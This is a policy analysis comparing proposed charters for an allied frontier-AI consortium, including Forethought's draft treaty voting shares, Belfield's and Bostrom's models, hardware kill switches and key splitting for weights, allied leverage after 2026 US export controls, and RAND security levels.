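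But allies have more to offer than they did in 1964. The United States did not need European technology to build its satellites, but it does need allied suppliers for its AI chips. Allies can therefore hold out for better terms, which could make negotiations slower.

Allied rules for AI would also need to account for how fast the technology changes. Intelsat's members could debate a satellite for 60 days before the voting threshold fell. If the computation used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase by about 30% in that time. Intelsat's interim agreements lasted eight and a half years, longer than the time between GPT-2 and the models of 2026.

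These differences affect each of the older rules, including those that Forethought later borrowed for its own proposed AI consortium.

| Rule | What it caused | What it would mean for a secret, fast-moving, dual-use technology |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by use, with supermajorities (Intelsat) | The United States led but needed some allied support | Acceptable to the largest member. A supermajority to approve a training run makes it easy to stop; a supermajority to halt one makes it hard |
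| Interim agreement (Intelsat) | A quick start, then a long delay before allies gained power | The most important models may exist before the members renegotiate |
| One member's company as manager (Intelsat) | Fast decisions and a conflict of interest | Fewer people know the secrets, but allies need their own experts inside the project |
| Equal votes (CERN) | Formal equality, with large contributors still able to bargain | The United States would probably refuse to let small members outvote it on military questions |
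| Open publication (CERN) | Wide scientific cooperation | Suitable for some safety research, but not for weights or dangerous findings |
| Optional programs (ESA) | Groups of members could proceed without the others | Useful for separate facilities or research, but one model's civilian and military abilities are hard to separate |
| Contracts in proportion to payment (ESA) | Political support, at some extra cost | More sites and suppliers to protect; safer for power and buildings than for model design |
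| Fixed national work shares (Airbus) | Lasting expertise, with hidden costs and poor coordination | Possible for chips and data centers, but slow and risky for a single training run |
| Tiers of access (F-35) | Allies took part while the United States kept the core technology | The best fit for secrecy, but allies would depend on American decisions they could not check |

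## Drafting an allied AI consortium: the proposed charters tested

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several charters for an international organization that would develop AI. Like Intelsat's negotiators, they had to decide which countries could join, how much each would pay and how votes would be decided. The earliest drafts were open to countries worldwide. Later ones reserve control for the United States and its allies, and one alternative would not create a new organization.

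### The first designs

In July 2023 Ho and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy AI from the leading companies or pay them to develop it, then distribute it to countries that the market served badly. Their examples of similar organizations included Gavi and the Global Fund, which pool money from governments and donors to fight disease in poorer countries. Governments could also offer countries membership in return for stricter AI rules or limits on military AI.

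The same model that helps a health ministry can help an attacker, so the Collaborative could spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Ho and colleagues replied that it would need a clear mandate and members who understood the risks of each model, but those requirements do not include a way to share a powerful model safely. They were also unsure how much access would benefit countries without the education and infrastructure to use it.

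That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud companies to block all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation GPT-4 had already used, and would restrict chip exports to countries that didn't join. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and share the benefits among its members.

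But if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory could lose control of it just as a company could, so it is hard to justify exempting the laboratory from the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that their consortium would put safety before speed. It would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

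A company with competitors could not wait like that, and the consortium could do so only while the ban held everywhere. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left aside whether countries would agree to a ban, but suggested that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and turn them into a treaty later. They also conceded one central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many separate groups, and offered a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise.

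### Belfield's partnership and its ranking

Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so his 2024 proposal includes only the United States, allied democracies and their companies. He expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object and, as a last resort, leave. The allies would not get formal votes, because Belfield worries that unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by contributions could each cause gridlock or let the others outvote Washington.

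The threat to leave gives some allies much more influence than others. The Netherlands could cause serious trouble by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines. A country that contributed only money would have little to bargain with once it had paid.

Belfield compared this partnership with a private project and a national one. In his ranking, 1 is best and 3 is worst.

| Property | Private | National | Allied | Main reason for the ranking |
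|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 | Several democratic governments would be accountable |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 | States can protect secrets better than companies, but allies give spies more targets |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | A clear lead leaves more time for testing |
| Non-adversarial | 2 | 3 | 1 | A joint project can signal its intentions better |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 | Rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack |
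| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 | Several governments would take part in decisions |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 | Private projects already exist |

Belfield did not measure any of these properties, and the ranks do not show how far apart the projects are. The table would look the same if the allied project were slightly safer than a national one but much harder to set up.

Belfield does not add up the ranks. The allied project would total 10 and the other two 16 each, where lower is better. But the result depends heavily on how he divided the properties. The properties non-adversarial, peaceful and not prone to misuse have identical ranks, as do legitimate and safe. If each group counts once, the totals are 7 for the allied project, 8 for the national one and 9 for the private one. Feasibility may also deserve more weight than the rest, because a project can only make people safer if it starts.

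More seriously, Belfield's design weakens his reasons for the ranking. He expects an allied project to be safer and less prone to misuse partly because it includes several decision-makers, yet he leaves the final decisions to one government. He replies that Washington would have to keep most of its partners reasonably satisfied or they would withdraw. He also expects public debate in several countries, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret even from most of Congress. Debate and consultation could expose a bad plan but would not stop a president determined to carry it out.

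### From a pilot to agreements with adversaries

To make the partnership more feasible, Belfield would build it in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance, because companies will already have claimed the current one.
2. The partnership builds a large data center, trains a frontier model and gives its members access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partnership buys newer chips and trains a larger model. It repeats this step every one to two years.
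4. The remaining private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries, who receive some information about its training runs and may be able to inspect its sites.

Members could use the pilot's model online, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. Belfield compares the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. Weights would be harder to guard than uranium, because a thief can copy them while leaving the originals in place.

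The gradual approach lets governments build trust before they commit hundreds of billions of dollars, but the companies would keep growing in the meantime. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training runs become 25 times larger in two years, so a pilot's model could fall far behind the frontier if governments took that long to judge it.

In the fourth phase, the number of leading Western projects would fall from perhaps four to one. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power and could discourage different approaches to AI. He replies that rising costs are already limiting frontier training to a few companies, and that Congress and the courts could oversee the partnership. But citizens of allied countries would then depend on American institutions to protect them.

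China would remain outside the project even in the final phase, but Belfield argues that the partnership could reassure China more easily than a secret national project could. The partners would already have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use. They could pass some of this on to China, along with edited safety results, without giving away the technology.

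### The draft treaty

Forethought proposes giving the allies formal votes. William MacAskill, a philosopher there, published the plan in January 2026 with a draft treaty in plain English. The draft is specific enough to test, though he calls it work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong and does not plan to continue this line of research.

The draft treaty names nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip supply chain. The draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan, China, the European Union and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later as ordinary members.

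These nine countries have not yet acted as a group on AI, even to protect technology, which would require much less trust than building a model together. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that ten countries signed the declaration in November. Only five of them are on MacAskill's list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign.

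Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the preference for democracies. If AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI might gain such a large advantage that it effectively became a world government. Several governments would then be safer than one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The survey is weak evidence about how those countries' governments would behave in a consortium, and the whole argument matters much less if AI progress is slow.

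Members would need the consortium's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project. The training would also need oversight to verify that the model was not becoming able to automate much of AI research. The consortium could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

When MacAskill published the draft, this limit was close to the size of the largest training runs. Berg and Ho's figures imply that the largest known run in mid-2025 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP in early 2026, so the leading companies would probably need permission from the start. At late-2025 prices, a data center costing about $8 billion could complete a run of this size in 100 days. Many governments and large companies could afford that, so the limit would be hard to enforce.

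**Development.** The consortium would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise do. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The larger runs would speed up AI development at first, which MacAskill accepts in return for a longer lead and more room to slow down later. This works only if the consortium does slow down, and members that had invested huge sums would be under pressure to continue.

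The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The treaty reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not broken the training limit or attacked members. Half of this would be divided equally among those countries and half by population. The consortium would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes with their shares.

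Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. If the members raised the $1 trillion that Forethought expects the largest run to cost by 2030, the United States would pay $520 billion, more than half of its annual defense budget, and the other founders would pay an average of about $19 billion each. Countries in good standing would apparently receive their 10% for free, so other investors would have to cover the remaining $100 billion.

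**Duration.** Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty is temporary. Members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought reasons that people will design better institutions after more thought and with help from advanced AI. But five years with AGI might be long enough for the largest member to make its control permanent.

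### Who would win a vote

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone with its 52%. Major decisions would need two-thirds. The treaty lists nine of them:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the principles that guide the AI's behavior, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
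- whether to transfer intellectual property to a company
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join
- which non-members are in good standing
- how to enforce the rules
- amendments to the treaty

Starting a training run is not on the list. Two-thirds of the votes would have to approve a general safety policy for larger models, but within that policy the United States could start a run by itself.

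The table below shows how the two-thirds rule would work as different investors bought shares. Forethought does not provide these figures, which were calculated independently from the draft's percentages. A major decision passes at 66.7%.

| Who votes | Voting shares | United States alone | United States and all other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries buy the whole 23%, but good-standing shares carry no votes | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
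| Companies buy the whole 23%, and good-standing shares carry votes | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have just enough votes for a major decision. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could defeat the proposal by changing sides, unless a country outside the group replaced its votes. The other eight founders hold only 15%, so they could not reach the more than 33% needed to block a proposal by themselves.

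If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States could make every major decision alone. It could also amend the charter to remove the two-thirds rule or the ban on an AI that is loyal to one country. This would be true even if the companies had no votes, because buying shares that countries might have bought would increase the US share of the remaining votes.

The "good-standing" shares probably carry no votes, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The plan also limits the board to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If nearly every country were in good standing, even India would receive only about 0.9% of the equity from these shares.

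The last row of the table therefore probably describes the consortium at the start, before it has sold shares to anyone else. The United States would have 78% of the votes when members chose the developer and set the limits on the AI's principles. It would lose sole control of major decisions only after countries outside the founding group had bought more than 11% of the equity. Intelsat's founders avoided this problem in 1964 by requiring a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member.

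In MacAskill's summary of the plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty is meant to spell out the same proposal, but it omits the second requirement.

Under the omitted requirement, the United States would need the support of five other founders for any major decision, regardless of who bought the shares. The Five Eyes countries would be one founder short and would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany to join them. Any four founders together could block a proposal. A country negotiating this treaty should insist on restoring the requirement and applying it to amendments, so that the United States could not delete it later.

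Requiring two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, would be another fix, but the six-of-nine rule is a better compromise. While only the founders could vote, the United States would need almost all of the other founders' 15% to reach two-thirds, so nearly every founder would have a veto.

Even with that rule, the United States would control everything outside the list of major decisions. MacAskill replies that the US would probably not join on weaker terms, and that without a consortium, one country might make every decision alone. He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. His reply is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that other governments could resist an authoritarian member. They could resist in a vote only if the dangerous decision was on the list, which is a good reason to add large training runs to it.

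A consortium without the United States would not have to accept these terms. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that mid-sized economies pool their pre-training and specialized data, and sell reliable AI to industries that need more control over their tools. These countries would keep their independence but start far behind. By the same paper's estimate, all countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

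MacAskill still tentatively favors an international project but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI research done by AI will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will make their AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Buying shares instead of founding an organization

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Bostrom proposes a model that builds on existing companies. Foreign governments, funds and individuals would buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate their work. Bostrom considers the present system a rough version of this model. He presents the model as an option to compare with others and says he is not strongly committed to it.

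His example is a single publicly traded American company with three kinds of shares. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares, which would carry one vote each. Class B shares would carry 10 votes each and Class C shares 1,000, and the company could restrict both to citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. Founders and other important parties might receive the Class C shares. No country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. The US government would promise not to nationalize it or impose confiscatory taxes, which would rule out Sanders's plan to take half of each large developer's stock.

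Investors could start at once under existing corporate law, and governments would not have to finance the project. Bostrom also argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects allies under a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, while the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including foreigners' property. He recalls that Roosevelt promised Churchill full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. That promise was an agreement between two leaders, so it had less legal force than the treaty Forethought proposes. Bostrom acknowledges that property rights have limits too, since the US government has frozen or seized foreign assets in national security crises.

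Foreign shareholders, however, might get very little control in return for their money. Bostrom does not specify how many shares of each class the company would issue. If 90% of the shares were Class A, 9% Class B and 1% Class C, the Class C holders would have about 85% of the votes. A country that owned 20% of the company, all in Class A shares, would have less than 2%. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely, but his model does not require it.

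Shares would not guarantee access to the technology either. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign investor in the company would have kept its shares but lost the use of those models. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales and that rivals such as China might therefore continue their own projects. He thinks they would have a stronger reason to continue them if the United States offered them no stake.

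A reader who had declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round objected that the model would legitimize an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, even though they had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that governments should hesitate to confiscate wealth from people who had followed the existing rules, but could tax it more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above $1 trillion. A higher tax answers the complaint about money, but founders with Class C shares would still control the company.

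Another reader asked what would stop a company from using AGI to seize power. Bostrom answered that both the company and the host government could block a dangerous system, while a state-run project would have only the government as a check. For an ally, though, both checks would be in a foreign country. Bostrom's model allows governments to add a treaty once they can agree on one, and an ally that wanted its own veto would probably need one.

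## Getting allies to join and holding members to the terms

An ally that wants a veto over a US-led project needs something to offer the United States in return and a way to enforce the veto. The allies' main asset is their place in the chip supply chain. MacAskill's plan would enforce the veto partly through hardware, with data centers in several countries, shared kill switches, and model weights that no member could unlock alone.

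### What each side can offer

The United States has the leading models, the deepest capital markets and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. But ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors for those machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Allied countries also have researchers, electricity and hundreds of millions of customers. In return, they want access to models that Washington cannot cut off at will, a share of the profits and some say over how the AI behaves.

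The Dutch might threaten to withhold ASML's EUV machines, but the US government could interrupt production of those machines because ASML builds their light source in San Diego.

Some embargoes would also work faster than others. Chip factories already own hundreds of EUV machines, so a Dutch ban on new ones would slow their expansion but would not stop production while ASML kept servicing the old ones. A South Korean embargo on memory would probably reduce the supply of new AI chips within months. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defense, so it would risk much more than the Netherlands would.

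### MacAskill's inducements and threats

In Forethought's plan, a few democracies would form a coalition and then bargain with the United States. They would offer to share the costs, provide talent and secure the chip supply. They could promise to fill American orders first, expand production and refuse to sell to countries that break the rules.

The offer to share costs is fairly weak. If the project cost $1 trillion, the eight other founders would pay about $150 billion, which the four largest American technology companies now spend in about 11 weeks. The United States also already has some of the control over supply that it would want. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's license to export an EUV machine to China lapse before the machine had shipped.

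Talent is a better offer for allies to make. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that foreign employees are crucial to American labs, and that keeping the June controls in place would have amounted to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. MacAskill expects some of these employees to become reluctant to help build AGI if the United States alone would control it. However, their home governments cannot promise their labor, and many of them have settled in America.

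MacAskill also lists threats. A threat is credible only if the country would still carry it out after Washington refused.

| Threat | How credible it is in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Withhold chipmaking machines or other supplies | Moderate if several countries act together, low for one alone |
| Sell them to China instead | Low; it would damage the ally's own security and invite American sanctions |
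| Ban citizens from working on US projects | Low; hard to enforce against people who already live abroad |
| Close markets to American AI | Moderate for government purchases, low for the whole economy |
| Buy many chips and reserve them for a joint project | Low; Washington can block the exports |
| Build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI" | Low with the money now available |
| Attack data centers or go to war | Very low for a country that depends on American protection |

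An ally that closed its market to American AI developers would hurt them, since Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. But the ally's own businesses would immediately lose those models. AI Frontiers suggests that allies could gain influence more constructively by building data centers that American developers need. A country could start building without a dispute, and spare capacity would give it something to sell, since Anthropic agreed in May to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

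MacAskill argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still control most decisions. Some evidence against this comes from June 2026, when Britain asked only for an exemption from the export controls on two models and the White House refused.

He also thinks threats would become more plausible if governments believed that AI was about to improve explosively, since countries outside the project could then lose all their power. But the US government would also see more to gain from going alone. The allies would probably get better terms by negotiating before either side is sure that such rapid improvement is coming.

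### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill would split computing power equally between the United States and the other founders, to stop the US from taking over every data center once it had AGI. His summary of the plan also includes kill switches and, "if technically feasible", encryption of the model weights, but the draft treaty includes neither.

An allied government can shut down a data center on its own soil by cutting the power, but it would need a remote kill switch to stop one in Texas. One design would give each chip a license that expired after, say, a week. The chip would stop working unless the founders sent a new license with their digital signatures before then. The country hosting the data center could not get around this by cutting the communication line, because the chip would receive no new license.

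Some of the technology exists, since chips already check the manufacturer's digital signature before they load their basic software. But no developer has announced a frontier data center that depends on licenses from several governments, and Nvidia argued in 2025 that kill switches in chips would benefit hackers. Relying on an American manufacturer would also weaken the allies' veto, because the US government could order it to sign new software that ignored the licenses.

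The plan gives the leaders of all founding members access to the switches but does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop a dangerous run that the United States wanted to continue. A hacker who broke into any of the nine systems could also stop the project. If each switch had an independent 1% chance of a false shutdown in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 9% (1 − 0.99⁹). Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk but would also slow a real emergency stop.

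The encryption itself is much closer to ready. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret key and divide the key among the nine founders so that any six could restore it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole polynomial, including the key, while five give no information about the key. The calculation uses a finite set of numbers instead of ordinary ones. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, protects a backup of its most important key in a similar way. Seven people hold parts of the backup, and any five of them can restore the key.

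Under the six-of-nine rule, six allies could unlock the weights without the United States, even though its 52% of the votes would let it block a decision to release them. Washington would probably object. The designers could instead split the key in half, give one half to the United States and let any five of the other eight founders together restore the second. Unlocking would still take six founders, but the United States would have to be one of them.

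The bigger weakness is when the model runs, because chips need the unencrypted weights to run it. Recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches a protected area of the chip, and can produce a signed report on the software in use. This protects well against remote hackers but less well against whoever owns the building. In October 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and could then undermine the checks on Nvidia's chips as well.

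A stronger design would split the model between countries. American servers could run the first half of its layers and German servers the second, so seizing either site would yield only half of the weights. But each token (a word or piece of a word) would require a round trip across the Atlantic before the model could start the next. At about 90 milliseconds per round trip, one user would get at most 11 tokens a second. The servers could handle many users at once, but AI agents would be very slow at long tasks.

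None of these measures would reliably hold the United States to the terms once it had a decisive lead. It could seize the American half of the data centers, and its companies would still have their own chips. If it had copied the weights, it could carry on at once. If not, the contractor's staff could use what they knew about how the model was trained to train another, perhaps within a few months. Allies could respond by stopping chip supplies, but existing chips would keep working.

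The code locks on American nuclear weapons stored in Europe are similarly meant to keep anyone who seizes a weapon from using it quickly. But the United States has the forces to recover a stolen weapon, whereas no ally could retake a data center in Texas. The project's locks would be much more useful early on, when the US still needed its partners and would lose more from a delay of a few months than from keeping its promises.

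### How allies reacted to losing Anthropic's models

The June 2026 controls showed allies that Washington could revoke their access. Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The June cutoff affected NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, among others. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that they received no notice and no date for the return of access.

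Britain and the European Union approached the White House separately, not as the coalition MacAskill recommends. Officials told Britain there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Access later returned, but there is no public sign that the allies were promised advance notice of another cutoff.

Politicians in several countries called for AI that their countries could control. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. AI Frontiers considered the immediate harm modest, since Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open models that were only months behind. It expected a longer cutoff to do more damage, especially to cyber defense. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* gave more weight to the loss of trust, because Washington had treated allies like adversaries while asking them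 to build on American AI.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in 2025 to work with allies on securing critical minerals, energy, chips and other supplies for the AI industry. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* puts its membership at 24 in June 2026 and names seven of MacAskill's nine founders as members, all but Canada and New Zealand.

On June 25, while most foreign users were still cut off from Anthropic's two models, 35 countries signed a Pax Silica declaration on "AI opportunity". Its text appears to match the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories "plan" to deepen cooperation on supply chains, "endeavor" to help investment cross borders and "intend" to expand access to computing power. The statement does not oblige them to supply anything, and it has no voting rules, penalties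 or protection against export controls.

A State Department representative told The National that American dominance is compatible with protecting critical technology, and that Pax Silica is based on that understanding. Allies can reasonably conclude that membership would not have spared them in June. Still, the meetings may make a later treaty easier by giving officials from the main chip countries a regular place to negotiate.

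### Europe's supercomputers and the new research lab

Some allies are also pooling computing power without the United States. Canada has joined EuroHPC, the network through which European countries jointly buy and run supercomputers. This gives Canadian researchers more machines, but EuroHPC's computers are small by the standards of frontier developers. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, whereas OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

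On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing power with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a nonprofit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027 for the laboratory, which it calls the European Future AI Lab.

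The lab will reportedly get 100 million hours of chip time a year and study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. These details need confirmation because they come from an article written by AI agents, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). If the figure is right, the lab will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running all year, which is enough for serious research but far too little to train a frontier model by current methods.

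The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative*, which discusses a similar European plan, argues that a nonprofit can explore risky ideas that commercial labs neglect under pressure to release products. The lab might find a cheaper way to reach the frontier, but its members cannot count on that when they negotiate with Washington.

### Anton Leicht's plan for a frontier project without the United States

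Just after the June cutoff, Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out what a serious attempt would take. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but because they need American security guarantees, he doubts they would reliably join.

The coalition would create a developer run like a private company but largely funded and owned by governments. Each country would appoint a senior official, separate from the technical staff, to handle relations with the developer. About seven leading researchers would found it and hire 150 senior researchers, mostly from American labs, and another 3,000 technical staff. It would also take over the best teams from companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Leicht thinks it might deploy a frontier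 model within two years of its launch.

He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years and warns that his numbers could be far off.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centers for them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
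| Parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power to use before the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents for early research | $3 billion |

Even $500 billion may be too little. The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic were each expected to have by the end of 2026, and the coalition would need up to four years to install them. Leicht replies in part that the project would need less capacity because it would have few customers to serve at first. But OpenAI used only about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025, so the saving would not make up for several more years of growth in American computing power.

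The project would also need Nvidia's chips, and Washington could block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold EUV machines and raw materials if the United States stopped the chips. Nvidia would then lose customers and supplies, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the sale. The shield might work if American officials expected the project to fail and so saw little danger in supplying it, but it would become less reliable as the project succeeded. It would also use up bargaining power that allies could otherwise use to win votes in an American-led consortium.

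Leicht expects Washington to tempt members away one at a time, for example with data center investment or exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, members would commit most of their money and other resources in advance and could not take them back if they left.

The European lab's initial funding is about 0.2% of Leicht's total. European governments have larger programs, but these have other purposes or lack firm funding:

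- The EU opened bidding in July for up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, puts the total at €30 billion, of which governments would provide about €10 billion. Only about €1 billion was committed at the time.
- Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into AI for industry, as Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports.
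- Eight European companies have drawn up AI projects, and a related plan for a privately funded chip design center aims for its first designs by 2028. Their funding was still unsettled in December, according to Kitson (2026), in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*.

The lab, the gigafactories and the industrial program would together come to roughly a tenth of Leicht's figure, even if all the money arrived.

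Leicht himself doesn't expect governments to attempt the project and still prefers agreements on access to American AI. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, also focuses on guaranteed access because a successful European frontier project would be so expensive.

He sees little strategic value in a cheaper project that stays a few months behind American models. If those models remain available, allies can import them, and if the US cuts off access, a weaker model won't make up for the loss. The June cutoff fell between these cases, since it lasted 18 days and other models could handle most tasks. A weaker allied model would have been a useful backup during that disruption, though it would not give allies equal power.

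### Signs that an alliance is failing

An ally whose only contract is with the developer can easily lose access, because the US government can override the developer. A stronger agreement would require the US government to give notice and written reasons for any cutoff, and would let the ally run a copy of the model on its own soil during a dispute. If the US government won't let any working copy leave the US, the ally should assume it can lose access overnight.

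Members could also lose leverage if they pay for the data centers years before their votes take effect, because they could no longer withhold the money when they might need to. Leicht's locked contributions would create the same problem for a member that stayed but objected to how the project was run. Members could instead release the money for each large training run separately, after agreeing on its safety rules. This would slow the project and make its funding less certain.

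Rival projects are harder to judge. Germany and the Netherlands, both on MacAskill's list of founders, are also founders of the new European lab, but that lab is too small to compete with an American-led consortium. It would be more worrying if a member reserved chips and electricity for its own frontier training run, or moved its best researchers out of the shared project. The United States could do this most easily. If it kept its strongest models in a private company or a classified program, its allies could be left with votes, kill switches and parts of a key over a model that no longer mattered.

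## Setting secrecy: who may see the models and the findings

Allies, Congress, outside scientists and voters can object to a classified American program only if they know it exists. Whoever sets a project's secrecy rules therefore also decides who can hold it to account.

A project can keep four things secret: the model's weights, the methods for training it, dangerous findings that researchers make with it, and the project's own existence or progress. Weights are computer files that a developer can restrict access to, but a training method may be an idea that a researcher can explain in conversation. People at risk from a dangerous finding, such as a new way to break encryption, often need to hear about it. Satellites can photograph a large data center, so a government can hide what it trains there more easily than it can hide the building.

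| Secret | Who decides: lab-led version | Who decides: state-run version | Who decides: allied consortium (Forethought's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company, within export rules | The government | Members with two-thirds of the votes, if they want to release them |
| Training methods | The company, which can treat them as trade secrets | The government, which can classify them | Members with two-thirds of the votes for transfers to a company; otherwise a simple majority |
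| Dangerous findings | The company, often after talking to officials | The government | A simple majority, which the United States holds alone |
| Existence and progress | The company, apart from what investors and regulators require | The president and the few members of Congress who know | Members know about the joint project but could each hide a separate one |

### RAND's five security levels

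RAND (2024) defined the levels SL1 to SL5 after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study focused on model weights because they combine the results of all the expensive work. It cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, but someone who already had the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker. The budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

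| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget | Typical protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Ordinary business security, such as login checks and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weights stay on company servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | $1 million | Few copies, close monitoring, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
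| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million | Strict vetting, physical limits on outgoing data, and chips that keep weights encrypted during use |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | $1 billion | Isolated networks, shielding against stray electronic signals, and checks on every hardware supplier |

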